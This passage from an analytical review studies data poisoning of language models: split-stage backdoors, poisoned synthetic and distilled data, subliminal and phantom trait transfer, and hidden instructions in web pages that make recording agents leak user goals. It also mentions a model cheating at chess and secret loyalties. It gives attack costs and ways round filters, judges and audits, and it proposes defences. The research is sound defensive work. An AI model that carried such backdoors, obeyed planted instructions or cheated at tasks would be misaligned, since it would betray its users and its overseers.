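L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to change. They act like imaginary clean examples that contain only the task (a) or only the trigger (c). If we set a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration, then 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 5,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.63, and adding 100,000 instead raises it to 0.76. Adding 100,000 unrelated clean examples leaves L at 0.03.

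The formula fits the general shape of the results, but Clarke and colleagues treat it as a simplified hypothesis. It does not explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from training on 50,000 or more poisoned lists and no clean data.

The effect also appeared with misbehaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating a grading script, under a system prompt that asked for this cheating. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, up from 4.3% before training. The rate was higher, at 15.7%, when the cheating examples made up only 20% of a set of the same size and the rest were honest answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt. It was 9.7% when general instruction data replaced the honest answers, and 6.0% when mathematics problems replaced them.

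The number lists show that inspecting examples one at a time can fail completely. In a sense, the developer supplies the missing fragment by mixing in clean data of the same kind. But Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models and did not test pretraining, where a quality filter might well remove thousands of bare number lists.

### Getting fragments through a real pipeline

In all these language-model experiments, the researchers put the poison directly into the training set. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested whether poisoning survives clean post-training, and Graf and colleagues tested whether it survives extraction and filtering, but neither used fragments.

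The survival rates for comments still allow a rough estimate of how many an attacker would have to post. A comment posted on a page with a comment section had about a 4% chance of reaching the training data (0.719 × 0.055). Getting 5,000 distance statements about one hidden city into a dataset would therefore take about 126,000 comments, compared with 6,300 for 250 complete samples. *Connecting the Dots* did not look for the smallest number of statements that works, so fewer may be enough. Ninety biographical details would take only about 2,300 comments, but it is unknown whether so few details would have any effect among billions of other documents.

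Fragments are also fragile if the attack needs every one of them. Suppose it needs four, and the attacker posts each 20 times. If each comment survives independently of the others, the chance that at least one copy of each fragment gets through is about 10%. A complete text posted 80 times has a 96% chance of getting through at least once.

An attacker can reduce this risk by making the fragments interchangeable. Any few distances are enough to locate a city, so losing most of them matters little. Some later attacks on federated learning gave participants overlapping pieces of the trigger, so that any three of the four covered all of it. The overlap puts more of the attack in each fragment, which makes the fragment easier to recognise.

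Federated learning is the closest thing to a test with separate sources, since each attacker is a different participant. But it involves no crawling or text filters, and in their experiments on repeated poisoning, Xie and colleagues had all the attackers take part in every round. A real server usually picks participants at random, so some pieces may arrive too rarely or too far apart for the attack to work.

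### Checking sources against one another

A check across sources would look for something the fragments share, such as a rare name or phrase that appears in several unrelated sources, always with the same unusual kind of answer. In Clarke and colleagues' data, the clue would be that every list from one batch addresses Michael and no other list does. In the city experiment, it would be a code name that appears only in the statements of distance.

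Finding these fragments takes a lot of work because the reviewer doesn't know which feature to look for. Deduplication can work on a huge dataset because a program can group copies by their resemblance, but fragments need not resemble each other at all. A pretraining dataset has billions of documents, and even 1,000 documents contain about 500,000 pairs to compare and about 41 billion possible groups of four.

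A developer could instead test for the effect by training small models on different mixtures of sources. With ten sources, leaving out one at a time takes eleven runs, including one with all ten. But if the attacker has spread interchangeable fragments evenly over four sources, removing one leaves three quarters of them in place, and the model may behave as before. Testing every possible mixture takes 1,023 runs, and the testers would still have to include the trigger in their tests to see the effect.

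Removing the features that distinguish one source from another before mixing the sources would take less work. Clarke and colleagues suggest deleting or standardising templates and tags that identify an example's source, though they have not tested this as a defence. Their result without names gives some reason to expect it to work when the trigger is such a label. It would not stop a trigger that is part of the ordinary content, such as a person's name in a news story.

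Comparing the data also requires someone to hold all of it. Federated learning is designed so that nobody does, and some systems encrypt the participants' changes to the model so that the server can recover only their sum. Commercial suppliers may also refuse to let a developer pool their data with a competitor's for inspection.

Language models could do some of the reading. GPT-3.5 could not work out the hidden city from 200 documents in its prompt, but it was not given a chance to reason before answering. A current model that could reason first would probably solve the puzzle easily. But someone would first have to pick those 200 documents out of the billions in the dataset and put them together.

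## The same poison budget split between two training stages

An attacker can divide poison among training stages as well as among websites. In June 2026 Sanderson and colleagues reported that poison in two successive stages of post-training can break a model's safety training even when the poison in either stage alone does little or nothing. Testing each stage's poison separately can therefore give false reassurance, which they call the "single-attacker illusion".

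### What each stage learns from, and who supplies it

Supervised fine-tuning is the stage that uses demonstrations. An attacker who writes one decides exactly which response becomes more probable.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) often comes next. It trains the model directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. If A is the preferred response and B the rejected one, training minimises

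loss = −ln σ(β × D), where D = ln[π(A)/π₀(A)] − ln[π(B)/π₀(B)]

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the fine-tuned model it started from, β is a constant (0.1 in this experiment), and σ is the same function as in the reward-model formula. D measures how much DPO has raised the probability of A relative to B. D starts at zero, and the loss falls as D grows. If an attacker swaps the two labels, training raises the relative probability of the worse response instead.

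An older method trains a reward model on the same kind of pairs. The language model then writes its own responses, and the reward model scores them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. An attacker who swaps labels can change the scores but doesn't write the responses.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) notes that in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, a single worker chose each prompt and ranked the two responses, so one dishonest worker could add a trigger and swap the label. Newer pipelines can do without such workers. The open model Olmo 3 used about 260,000 preference pairs. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a fixed rule produced 125,000 of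 them and GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000. The rule pairs a response with a clearly worse one, following a principle that the developers describe in *Olmo 3* (2025). To swap these labels, an attacker would need access to the judging model or the developer's own systems.

Text written by outsiders can still enter both stages. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces a list of Olmo 3's sources. In that list, WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, accounts for about 302,000 demonstrations and 30,000 preference pairs.

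### Small doses in fine-tuning and DPO

Sanderson and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each on 24,500 demonstrations, of which 4,500 showed the model refusing a harmful request. To poison a refusal, they added the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games" to the prompt and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. For preference training, they used the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, where they added the same sentence to randomly chosen prompts and swapped their preference labels. They measured attack success on 250 new harmful requests containing the sentence.

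Right after fine-tuning, poisoning 2% of the refusals was enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time, and the models almost never complied without the trigger. Clean DPO then reduced the success rate to about zero at every model size, even though the clean pairs did not contain the trigger.

The most detailed comparison used Qwen3 1.7B. In the table, percentages of demonstrations are out of the 4,500 refusals, not all 24,500 demonstrations. The numbers of preference pairs are based on the assumption that Sanderson and colleagues used the whole harmlessness set, which has about 42,500 pairs according to Rando and Tramèr.

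| Poisoned refusals | Poisoned preference pairs | Sum of percentages | Poisoned examples | Attack success after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (180) | none | 4% | 180 | 0% |
| none | 1.5% (638) | 1.5% | 638 | 92.8% |
| none | 2% (850) | 2% | 850 | 100% |
| 0.5% (22) | 1% (425) | 1.5% | 447 | 100% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (212) | 2.5% | 302 | 60.8% |

The poisoned demonstrations have no effect until some preference labels are poisoned too, so Sanderson and colleagues are speaking loosely when they call the two contributions "additive".

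### Equal percentages, unequal numbers

The paper describes 1.5% in DPO alone and 0.5% in one stage plus 1% in the other as the same total budget. But adding these percentages doesn't give a meaningful total, because 1% of the refusals is 45 examples while 1% of the preference pairs is 425.

The split looks better when measured by the number of poisoned examples. Splitting the poison reached 100% success with about 447 examples, 30% fewer than the 638 that reached 92.8% in DPO alone. The difference in success is modest, at 18 of the 250 test requests. But DPO poison alone needed 2% of the pairs to reach 100%, so the 22 demonstrations replaced several hundred swapped labels at most.

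Counted in examples, the attack in the last row is the smallest of the four that had any success, although Sanderson and colleagues present it as a larger budget that did worse because the attacker allocated it badly. It used half as many swapped labels as the successful split, and its 68 extra demonstrations did not make up for the difference.

Even with equal numbers of poisoned examples, the two budgets would still differ in some ways. A demonstration contains a whole harmful answer, while a swapped label only reverses a choice between two existing answers. The learning rate was also ten times higher in fine-tuning than in DPO. Sanderson and colleagues chose the poisoned pairs at random, but *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) found that poisoning 0.5% of the pairs could be enough for a backdoor in DPO if the attacker picked the most influential ones. An attacker may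 also find it much easier to get a job writing demonstrations than to alter preference labels, or the reverse.

It is unclear how these numbers would grow with the dataset. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's datasets contain 2,152,112 demonstrations and 259,922 preference pairs. One per cent of those pairs is about 2,600. If the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share, 425 pairs (0.16%) would still be enough.

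The 250-document result supports the smaller figure, but preference training may be different. Clean text hardly affects what a model does after a rare trigger, but clean preference pairs suppressed this backdoor even though they didn't contain its trigger. Rando and Tramèr also found that two passes over data with 3% poison had less effect than one pass over data with 5%, and took this as a sign that the share of poisoned examples matters more than their number. But repeating an example is not the same as adding a new one, so the question remains open.

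### Poisoned reward models

Rando and Tramèr had already shown that reward models are easy to poison. When they poisoned 0.5% of the training pairs (212), a 7-billion-parameter reward model ranked the safe response higher in only 42.5% of test pairs containing the trigger, down from 73.3%. Getting the behaviour into the language model itself took far more poison, about 5% of the pairs (more than 2,100).

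The difficulty probably arises because PPO's reward model only scores responses that the language model writes. If the language model always refuses, it never writes the harmful answers that the poisoned reward model would score highly. Poisoned demonstrations remove this obstacle by teaching the language model to write such answers when the trigger is present.

Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning one stage alone had almost no effect, whether they followed poisoned demonstrations with clean PPO or clean demonstrations with PPO in which 5% of the preference pairs were poisoned. Poisoning 2% of the refusals (90 demonstrations) and 5% of the pairs (about 2,100) together produced a working backdoor in the larger models. According to the paper's text, Qwen3 1.7B resisted even with 10% of the pairs poisoned, but the paper also labels a chart of successful combined attacks with that model's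 name, probably by mistake.

Rando and Tramèr's 5% attack poisoned two stages, because they also included the poisoned examples in supervised fine-tuning, "out of simplicity". Its success therefore does not necessarily contradict the finding that poisoning only the reward model's training data fails, although they state that the attack also works with clean fine-tuning data.

### Silenced or removed

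Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. Suppose, hypothetically, that after poisoned fine-tuning the odds of complying with a harmful request are 10 to 1 with the trigger and 1 to 100 without it. If clean DPO divides both by 150, the odds with the trigger fall to 1 to 15. The backdoor seems to have gone, but the trigger still multiplies the odds of compliance by 1,000. If swapped preference labels limit the reduction on triggered prompts to a factor of 3, the odds stay above 3 to 1 and the backdoor still works.

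The two-stage experiments don't establish this, however. In every successful combination, the preference data was poisoned from the start, so the backdoor never had to survive clean preference training. The experiments do show that poisoned demonstrations make a later attack easier.

A three-stage experiment is a better test. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned the demonstrations, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with 5% of the reward model's pairs poisoned. The backdoor did not return. The attack worked when they poisoned both DPO and PPO, and when they poisoned all three stages. In this case, the clean middle stage came close to removing the backdoor, or at least left too little of it for the later poison to revive.

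Other papers give more direct evidence of silencing. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, removed backdoors from an 8-billion-parameter model by further fine-tuning and then examined its internal activity. The model behaved normally, but traces of the trigger still appeared in its middle layers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can likewise confine bad behaviour to particular contexts instead of removing it. In Zhan, Lyu and colleagues' *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning cut the success rate of a credential-stealing backdoor from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model. Clean reinforcement learning on graded tasks then barely changed these rates.

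The effect of a clean stage also depends on what it trains the model to avoid. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* used clean DPO on safety preferences from the same HH-RLHF dataset, but its backdoor made an agent run a malicious command. With file paths as the trigger, the success rate was 92.0% before DPO and 91.3% after. Preference pairs that teach a model to refuse harmful requests directly counter a backdoor for answering such requests, but they have little to do with the commands an agent runs during an ordinary task.

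### Two attackers who do not coordinate

The combined attacks so far used the same trigger in both stages, which is what we would expect if one attacker had poisoned both or two attackers had agreed on the trigger. The name "single-attacker illusion" is therefore slightly misleading, because a single attacker with access to two stages can exploit the illusion.

Sanderson and colleagues also simulated two attackers who didn't know about each other. They poisoned 1% of Llama's refusals with one trigger and 1% of its DPO pairs with another, then scored the answers to harmful requests with a clean reward model, which gives lower scores to more harmful answers.

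| Trigger in the prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.14 |
| The fine-tuning attacker's | 0.44 |
| The DPO attacker's | −5.23 |
| Both | close to the DPO attacker's alone |

Almost all of the effect came from the later attacker's poison. With PPO and 3% of the preference pairs poisoned, the fine-tuning trigger had no measurable effect and the preference-data trigger had very little. So two unrelated attackers don't get the benefit of a combined attack just by poisoning the same model. They need to coordinate, though agreeing on one sentence might be enough.

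Attackers who don't coordinate can disrupt each other's backdoors. In 115 experiments, Huang and colleagues installed a second backdoor on top of an existing one as a possible defence. The second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of the experiments. In some of the others, the first trigger began to set off the second backdoor's action.

But backdoors can also strengthen each other. When Huang and colleagues trained two to four backdoors into a model together, later fine-tuning erased only about 36% of them. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) found that several triggers can coexist and reinforce each other, especially when the model represents them similarly. In both studies, the backdoors entered the model together rather than in successive stages, so unrelated attackers might interfere less with each other if their poison ends up in the same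 dataset.

### Rewards based on rules

Many developers now use graded tasks for part of post-training. Sanderson and colleagues point out that these tasks have no preference labels to swap, so they describe GRPO, a common algorithm for such training, as robust to preference poisoning.

This stage can still be poisoned through its prompts. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) did so without changing the checking program. Each poisoned prompt tied a problem with a checkable answer to a harmful request, so that the model tended to earn the reward only when it complied with both. About 200 such prompts, in training sets of roughly 8,000 to 13,000, were enough to plant a backdoor. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers to prompts containing the trigger rose from 13.9% to 67.1%.

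Clean reinforcement learning can also strengthen poison from an earlier stage. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 on examples in which the model forwards the user's question to a server run by the attacker. After fine-tuning, the models did this on at most 0.2% of prompts. The server returned correct answers, so forwarding a question earned more reward than attempting it unaided. After reinforcement learning on clean data, the rate rose to 40–98% on prompts like those in training and 13–30% on new kinds of prompt.

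The attacker needs no poison in the later stage, but does need a server that the model can reach throughout training. A developer would stop this version of the attack by cutting off internet access during training. The amplification also failed when the fine-tuning data contained less poison, so a small amount of bad behaviour doesn't always grow.

### Auditing one stage at a time

A developer might audit a supplier's demonstrations by fine-tuning a trial model on them, running clean DPO and testing the result. With the poison that Sanderson and colleagues used, the attack success rate in this test would be 0%, even if the tester knew the trigger. A separate audit of the reward model's data through PPO would also miss the backdoor, which appears only when both poisoned datasets are used in the same training run. The developer therefore has to test the model produced by the full training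 sequence.

The developer also has to repeat the test after each later stage. Lai and colleagues show that a model can do almost perfectly on the test before reinforcement learning and very badly afterward, even if all the data used between the two tests is clean. They suggest monitoring which tools a model uses during training. General-purpose checks did poorly at this in their experiments. Llama Guard, a program that flags harmful content, caught none of the calls to the attacker's server in a sample of 409 transcripts. A language model acting as an auditor flagged 22 transcripts and was right about one. They think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably have found the calls to the server.

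A developer testing the finished model still doesn't know which trigger to look for, but the split attack provides a clue because the same trigger has to appear in both datasets. In this experiment the trigger was a sentence at the end of about 425 preference prompts and 22 demonstrations, so a program that counts phrases repeated across the two datasets could have listed it for review. An attacker could make the search harder by using a topic or a writing style as the trigger. The developer could also check provenance records, the logs of where each example came from, to see whether one contractor supplied data for both stages. Large data suppliers may routinely supply both, which would let one compromised company place both halves of the attack.

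## Synthetic data generated by a poisoned model

Models now write much of the data that developers once paid people to write. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, credit this practice with better reasoning, recall of facts and instruction-following in the trained models. The model that writes the data is the generator, or teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student. The data takes three main forms:

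- New examples: the generator answers prompts from public datasets, users or paid writers, and the answers become demonstrations.
- Rewritten web text: a model rephrases messy web pages in cleaner prose, and the developer uses the result for pretraining.
- Recorded agent sessions: a strong model browses websites or uses tools, and a cheaper model trains on the record of what it saw and did. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) describe this practice in *Malice in Agentland* as a replacement for costly human demonstrations.

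If an attacker has poisoned the generator or the material it works from, the student model may receive almost none of the poison, or far more than the attacker planted.

### Ordinary poison rarely gets through

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on sets of 4,000 to 5,000 examples, 2% of them poisoned. Some of the poison had no trigger and taught the model to praise Donald Trump, give a wrong value for the constant e, or recommend OpenAI as the best technology company. The rest planted backdoors. The researchers then gave the poisoned models ordinary prompts and measured the infection rate, the share of answers that contained the attacker's content.

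The infection rates for ordinary poison were below 0.5%, with one exception at 1.1%. The generator produces the attacker's content only when a prompt calls for it, and few prompts do. In the three public datasets the researchers examined, at most 0.24% of the prompts were related to the poisoned subjects. Poisoning the generator more heavily doesn't help, because the attacker has no control over the prompts.

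Liang and colleagues conclude that training on synthetic data is strongly resistant to ordinary poisoning. That seems right for backdoors whose trigger almost never appears in ordinary prompts, but less convincing for poison tied to a topic. Tulu-3, one of the datasets, has 939,343 prompts. At an infection rate of 0.24%, a student trained on answers to all of them could receive about 2,250 poisoned answers, and few clean answers on the same topic to counteract them. If the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share, a low infection rate offers little protection in a large dataset.

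### Poison designed to spread

The same researchers designed poison that does not depend on the prompt. Their Virus Infection Attack inserts the attacker's text into otherwise normal answers on unrelated subjects, so the generator learns to insert it almost anywhere. The table compares this poison with ordinary poison at the same 2% rate. "Success" is the attack success rate in the generator itself.

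| Attacker's aim | Ordinary: success | Ordinary: infection rate | Designed to spread: success | Designed to spread: infection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value for e | 100% | 0.22% | 94.7% | 62.4% |
| Recommending OpenAI | 5.3% | 0.06% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Backdoor: negative answers | 99.5% | 0.15% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| Backdoor: refusing requests | 100% | 0.02% | 58.3% | 56.9% |

The results in the first two rows come from searching for the best places to insert the text. Inserting it at random places already gave infection rates of 40% to 67%, so most of the effect comes from the insertion itself. According to Liang and colleagues, student models trained on the generated data showed the attacker's behaviour about as often as the poisoned generators did.

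The backdoors became less reliable in the generator. Using half of the poison in the ordinary way restored the success rate to 100% in the last two rows and kept the infection rate above 70%. But the researchers warn that this mixture may not work as well in the student.

An attack that puts the same message into half of all answers is also easy to notice. The researchers made the inserted text fit its surroundings better by having a model write linking phrases, but this lowered the infection rates for the three attacks without a trigger to between 14% and 58%. Even at 14%, someone who reads 20 generated answers has about a 95% chance of seeing the message at least once. Automatic checks did less well. A program that detects sudden jumps in perplexity caught 87% of the samples with randomly inserted text, but only 29% of those with well-placed and well-linked text. It also flagged about 14%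 of clean samples.

### Rewriting as a filter

A clean model can remove poison from web pages by rewriting them. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the Dolma 3 quality filters. They added one of four kinds of poison to each page, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Poison | What had to survive | Share of pages where it did |
|---|---|---|
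| Gibberish after a trigger | trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeating the prompt after a trigger | the repeated text | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | the trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | the harmful content | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company or product beats a rival | the claim | 65.3% |

The rewriter removed random characters and meaningless strings because they are not good prose. It kept about two thirds of the false or one-sided claims, which were already fluent sentences. To get 250 samples past this step, an attacker would need about 20,800 pages of gibberish to reach the rewriter, but only about 380 pages with a claim. Triggered backdoors survived only in part. The rewriter kept most of the harmful answers but removed the trigger, so a model trained on the rewritten text can't learn when to give those answers.

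The trigger in this test was a meaningless string of letters, and the other triggers the researchers tried survived no better. They did not report a test with a trigger made of ordinary words, such as a person's name, which a good paraphrase would probably keep. The filter also works only if the developer discards the original pages. And rewriting could help an attacker who has posted the same claim on many sites. If the developer removes duplicates only after rewriting, the copies will have different wording and may all stay in the dataset.

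### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these tests, the poison had to appear in the generated text. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a generator can also pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, in which a teacher model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on them also comes to prefer owls. The preference transferred when both models came from the same base model, but not when GPT-4.1 wrote the numbers for a Qwen model.

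A short calculation shows why a shared base helps. Let θ₀ be the parameters of the base model and θ₀ + Δ those of the teacher. On number prompts, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by about JΔ, where the matrix J gives the effect of each parameter on each output. A student that starts at θ₀ and trains to match those outputs, with squared error as its loss, first changes its parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this change and Δ is

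Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

This can never be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction and may pick up the teacher's preference for owls along with the numbers. If the student has a different base model, its J and starting point differ, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Later work has relaxed the condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

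In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer between different models, though it was usually weak. They ran thousands of tests on small models and counted a success when the student was more likely to name the target animal than every control student was.

| Teacher and student (Pythia, 160 million parameters, unless stated) | Share of runs that succeeded | Median rise in those runs |
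|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A preference for an animal is harmless, but Dubiński and colleagues passed on a backdoor in the same way. Their teacher models answered in French on 95.5% of prompts that contained a woman's name. Students trained on 90,000 of a teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French, did so on 23.5% of such prompts. The students never answered in French when the prompt had a man's name or no name.

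Those students trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry much more information than the text alone. A developer that distils its own models has these probabilities, but a company that buys a dataset normally gets only text. When students trained on text alone, the researchers needed 4.5 million sequences, and the rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%.

A supplier could meet the shared-base condition for customers who fine-tune a popular open model. This would be much harder if the customer keeps its base model secret, unless the customer generates data with a poisoned copy of its own model. Filtering is also difficult. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that earlier work found most of the effect depends on a few tokens, where teachers with different traits would have written different things. A buyer who doesn't know the trait has no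 second teacher to compare with, which makes those tokens hard to find.

### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) passed a hidden preference between model families using ordinary questions and answers instead of numbers. They told a teacher, either Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, to love one of four targets: Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The teacher then gave short answers to prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions.

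The researchers removed every answer that matched any of about 100 search patterns for the target. They then gave GPT-5.1-mini an explanation of the attack, had it rate each remaining answer three times, and discarded any answer with even a slight sign of favouring the target. The answers left were short and dull, such as a temperature conversion or a sentence in the passive voice.

Students trained on this data were then asked 50 variants of a question about their favourite leader, country or religion. The table shows how often two of these students named the target after training on answers from Gemma-3. Students trained on clean data almost never named it.

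| Target | GPT-4.1: no real defence | GPT-4.1: informed judge | GPT-4.1: paraphrased | GPT-4.1 Mini: no real defence | GPT-4.1 Mini: informed judge | GPT-4.1 Mini: paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% | 36% | 32% | 52% |

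For "no real defence", the researchers removed a random 10% of the data. The informed judge was a model that was told the target, the method and the generator, and it filtered the data in a second round. It removed less than 6% of the samples, although a similar judge caught every sample from several older attacks. For paraphrasing, another model rewrote every answer.

Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. That is fair for the judge, but paraphrasing cut the rate by more than half for three of the four targets in GPT-4.1 Mini. Each test had only 50 questions, so differences of about ten points may be noise. None of the eleven defences they tried stopped the attack for all the targets they tested. The most demanding defence was a classifier trained on real samples of the poison, which no defender would have. It reduced the rate for Stalin to zero but left the rates for the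 other three targets between 34% and 56%.

Nobody has identified what carries the preference. The researchers suggest that models of every family learn similar associations between turns of phrase and well-known people or places, so a slight slant in wording has the same associations in all of them. This explanation is supported by the finding that answers to open-ended prompts carried much more of the effect than answers to narrower ones.

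The attack works only when poisoned samples make up a large share of the data. It worked as well with 2,000 poisoned samples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000, which are both 40%. The share matters here, unlike in the 250-document experiment, probably because the preference has no trigger. Mixing a poisoned dataset with plenty of clean data of the same kind should therefore weaken the attack.

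The researchers also made a version with a trigger. They rewrote the prompts with a slant towards Reagan, wrote the answers with a slant towards Catholicism, and mixed 25,000 of these pairs with 25,000 clean ones. The students then favoured Catholicism more when a prompt mentioned Reagan. The reverse pairing worked much worse. Asking the models directly about their preferences exposed the version without a trigger in every test but was much less effective against the triggered one.

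Draganov and colleagues chose their attack with secret loyalties in mind, but naming a favourite president requires much less of a model than secretly working for one. A secretly loyal model would have to recognise chances to help its principal, act on them over many steps and behave normally when tested. The closest result comes from Dubiński and colleagues, who used a teacher model that cheated at a computer chess game, for instance by overwriting the board position. Students trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. However, the students shared a base model with the teacher and trained on its probabilities, and cheating at one game is a much narrower behaviour than secret loyalty.

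### Social bias in stories and code

In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to pass on stereotypes. They first weakened a teacher model's safety training by fine-tuning it on about 6,000 examples of reckless advice on extreme sports. Then they gave it a system prompt stating a stereotype, such as that men are better leaders, and had it write stories, code or solutions to mathematics problems. They used a keyword filter and a judge model to remove anything that referred to the stereotyped group.

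They measured bias with questions that don't contain enough information to answer, so that "unknown" is the only correct reply. The score is

bias score = (tendency to pick the stereotype) × (1 − accuracy) × 100

Training on about 3,700 stories raised the score by an average of 25.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 19.5 for Mistral-7B and 16.4 for OLMo-2-7B. These averages use the highest score each student reached during training, so they overstate the attack's effect. Training on code had a smaller effect, and training on mathematics had almost none, probably because a correct solution leaves little freedom in wording.

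The results depended heavily on the choice of teacher. When each student trained on data from its own model family, Mistral's average score rose by 19.3 points and OLMo's by 13.5. When they trained on data from Llama, Mistral's rose by 6.6 points and OLMo's fell by 2.7. Phantom Transfer crossed families much more easily, but the two experiments differ in so many ways that the reason is unclear. A teacher with its safety training intact produced data that reduced bias, even with the stereotype in its prompt.

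Cho and colleagues also tested a way to screen such data. For each answer, they calculated

w = ln p(answer | prompt, stereotype) − ln p(answer | prompt)

which is positive if the answer becomes more probable when the model has the stereotype in its prompt. They did the same with 20 neutral sentences of similar structure, and flagged a dataset if its average w for the stereotype was more than three standard deviations above the average for the neutral sentences. This flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It found all six datasets with the religious stereotype, but only one of six with the stereotype about gender.

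The buyer has to guess which bias to test for and needs access to the generator, because scoring the data with a model from another family produced false alarms. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude could likewise learn to write training data that passed a safety screen but still made a small model misaligned.

### Recorded agent sessions

An attacker can poison recorded sessions without altering the teacher model or the dataset. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output, and the teacher follows them while the developer is recording. The session then goes into the training data as an example of good work.

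In one experiment, copies of Llama-3.1-70B explored websites, while other copies described what each session had achieved and kept only the sessions that made sense. Some pages contained hidden instructions to send the user's goal to an outside server. Despite the quality check, the final dataset of about 54,000 samples included 1,242 in which the model did so. In a second experiment, the instructions came from a logging tool, and 200 of 4,000 samples were poisoned.

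| Experiment | Student obeys the hidden instructions before training | After training | Tasks completed before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 41% | 91.7% | 0.6% | 16.3% |
| Tool use | 17% | 100% | 22.6% | 43.8% |

The student models had become much more useful as well as much less safe, so a developer who looked only at completed tasks would have been pleased with the data. The trigger is the hidden instruction itself, so the attack makes an existing weakness much worse rather than adding a backdoor that responds to a harmless phrase.

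Three of the four programs that screen for harmful content did poorly. The fourth, AprielGuard, caught 69.3% of the poisoned web samples without flagging any clean ones, which would leave about 380 poisoned samples. The researchers argue that this is still enough for an attack. When they placed poison directly in the web data, it took at least 225 samples to have any effect, and 454 gave a success rate of 99.1%. Since 380 is between these numbers, the attack would probably work at least some of the time, but the researchers didn't train a model on the screened data.

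A lone actor could set up a page with hidden instructions, but getting a teacher to visit it often enough is harder. The experiment doesn't show how many pages that would take, because the researchers inserted the instructions into pages the teacher was already visiting. An attacker who controlled a popular tool would be better placed, since every session that uses the tool could be affected.

### One generator behind many datasets

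Suppose 250 websites each carry one poisoned page and a company trains a generator on all of them. If the generator then writes data for ten developers, any poison that survives reaches each of them from a single source. Blocking the 250 websites no longer helps those developers. A developer that buys data from two companies may still have only one source, if both companies used the same generator.

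How much poison ends up in the synthetic data depends on the type of poison. A backdoor that makes the model output gibberish in response to a rare trigger would probably not appear in the generated text. A slant on a particular topic would appear whenever a prompt raised that topic. Poison designed to spread could grow from 2% of the generator's training data to more than half of its output.

Provenance records would let buyers trace such data, provided that they describe how each example came about and not only who sold it.

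| What the supplier records | What the buyer could do with it |
|---|---|
| Generator, exact version and base model | Find all data from a model that later turns out to be poisoned, check whether it shares a base with the buyer's own model, and choose the right model for screening |
| Full prompt, including the system prompt | Look for instructions to favour someone, and generate fresh answers for comparison |
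| Original page behind each rewritten text | Remove everything that came from a compromised website |
| Pages and tool outputs in each agent session | Search for hidden instructions and remove the sessions that contain them |
| Filters and later edits | See how the supplier selected or changed the examples |

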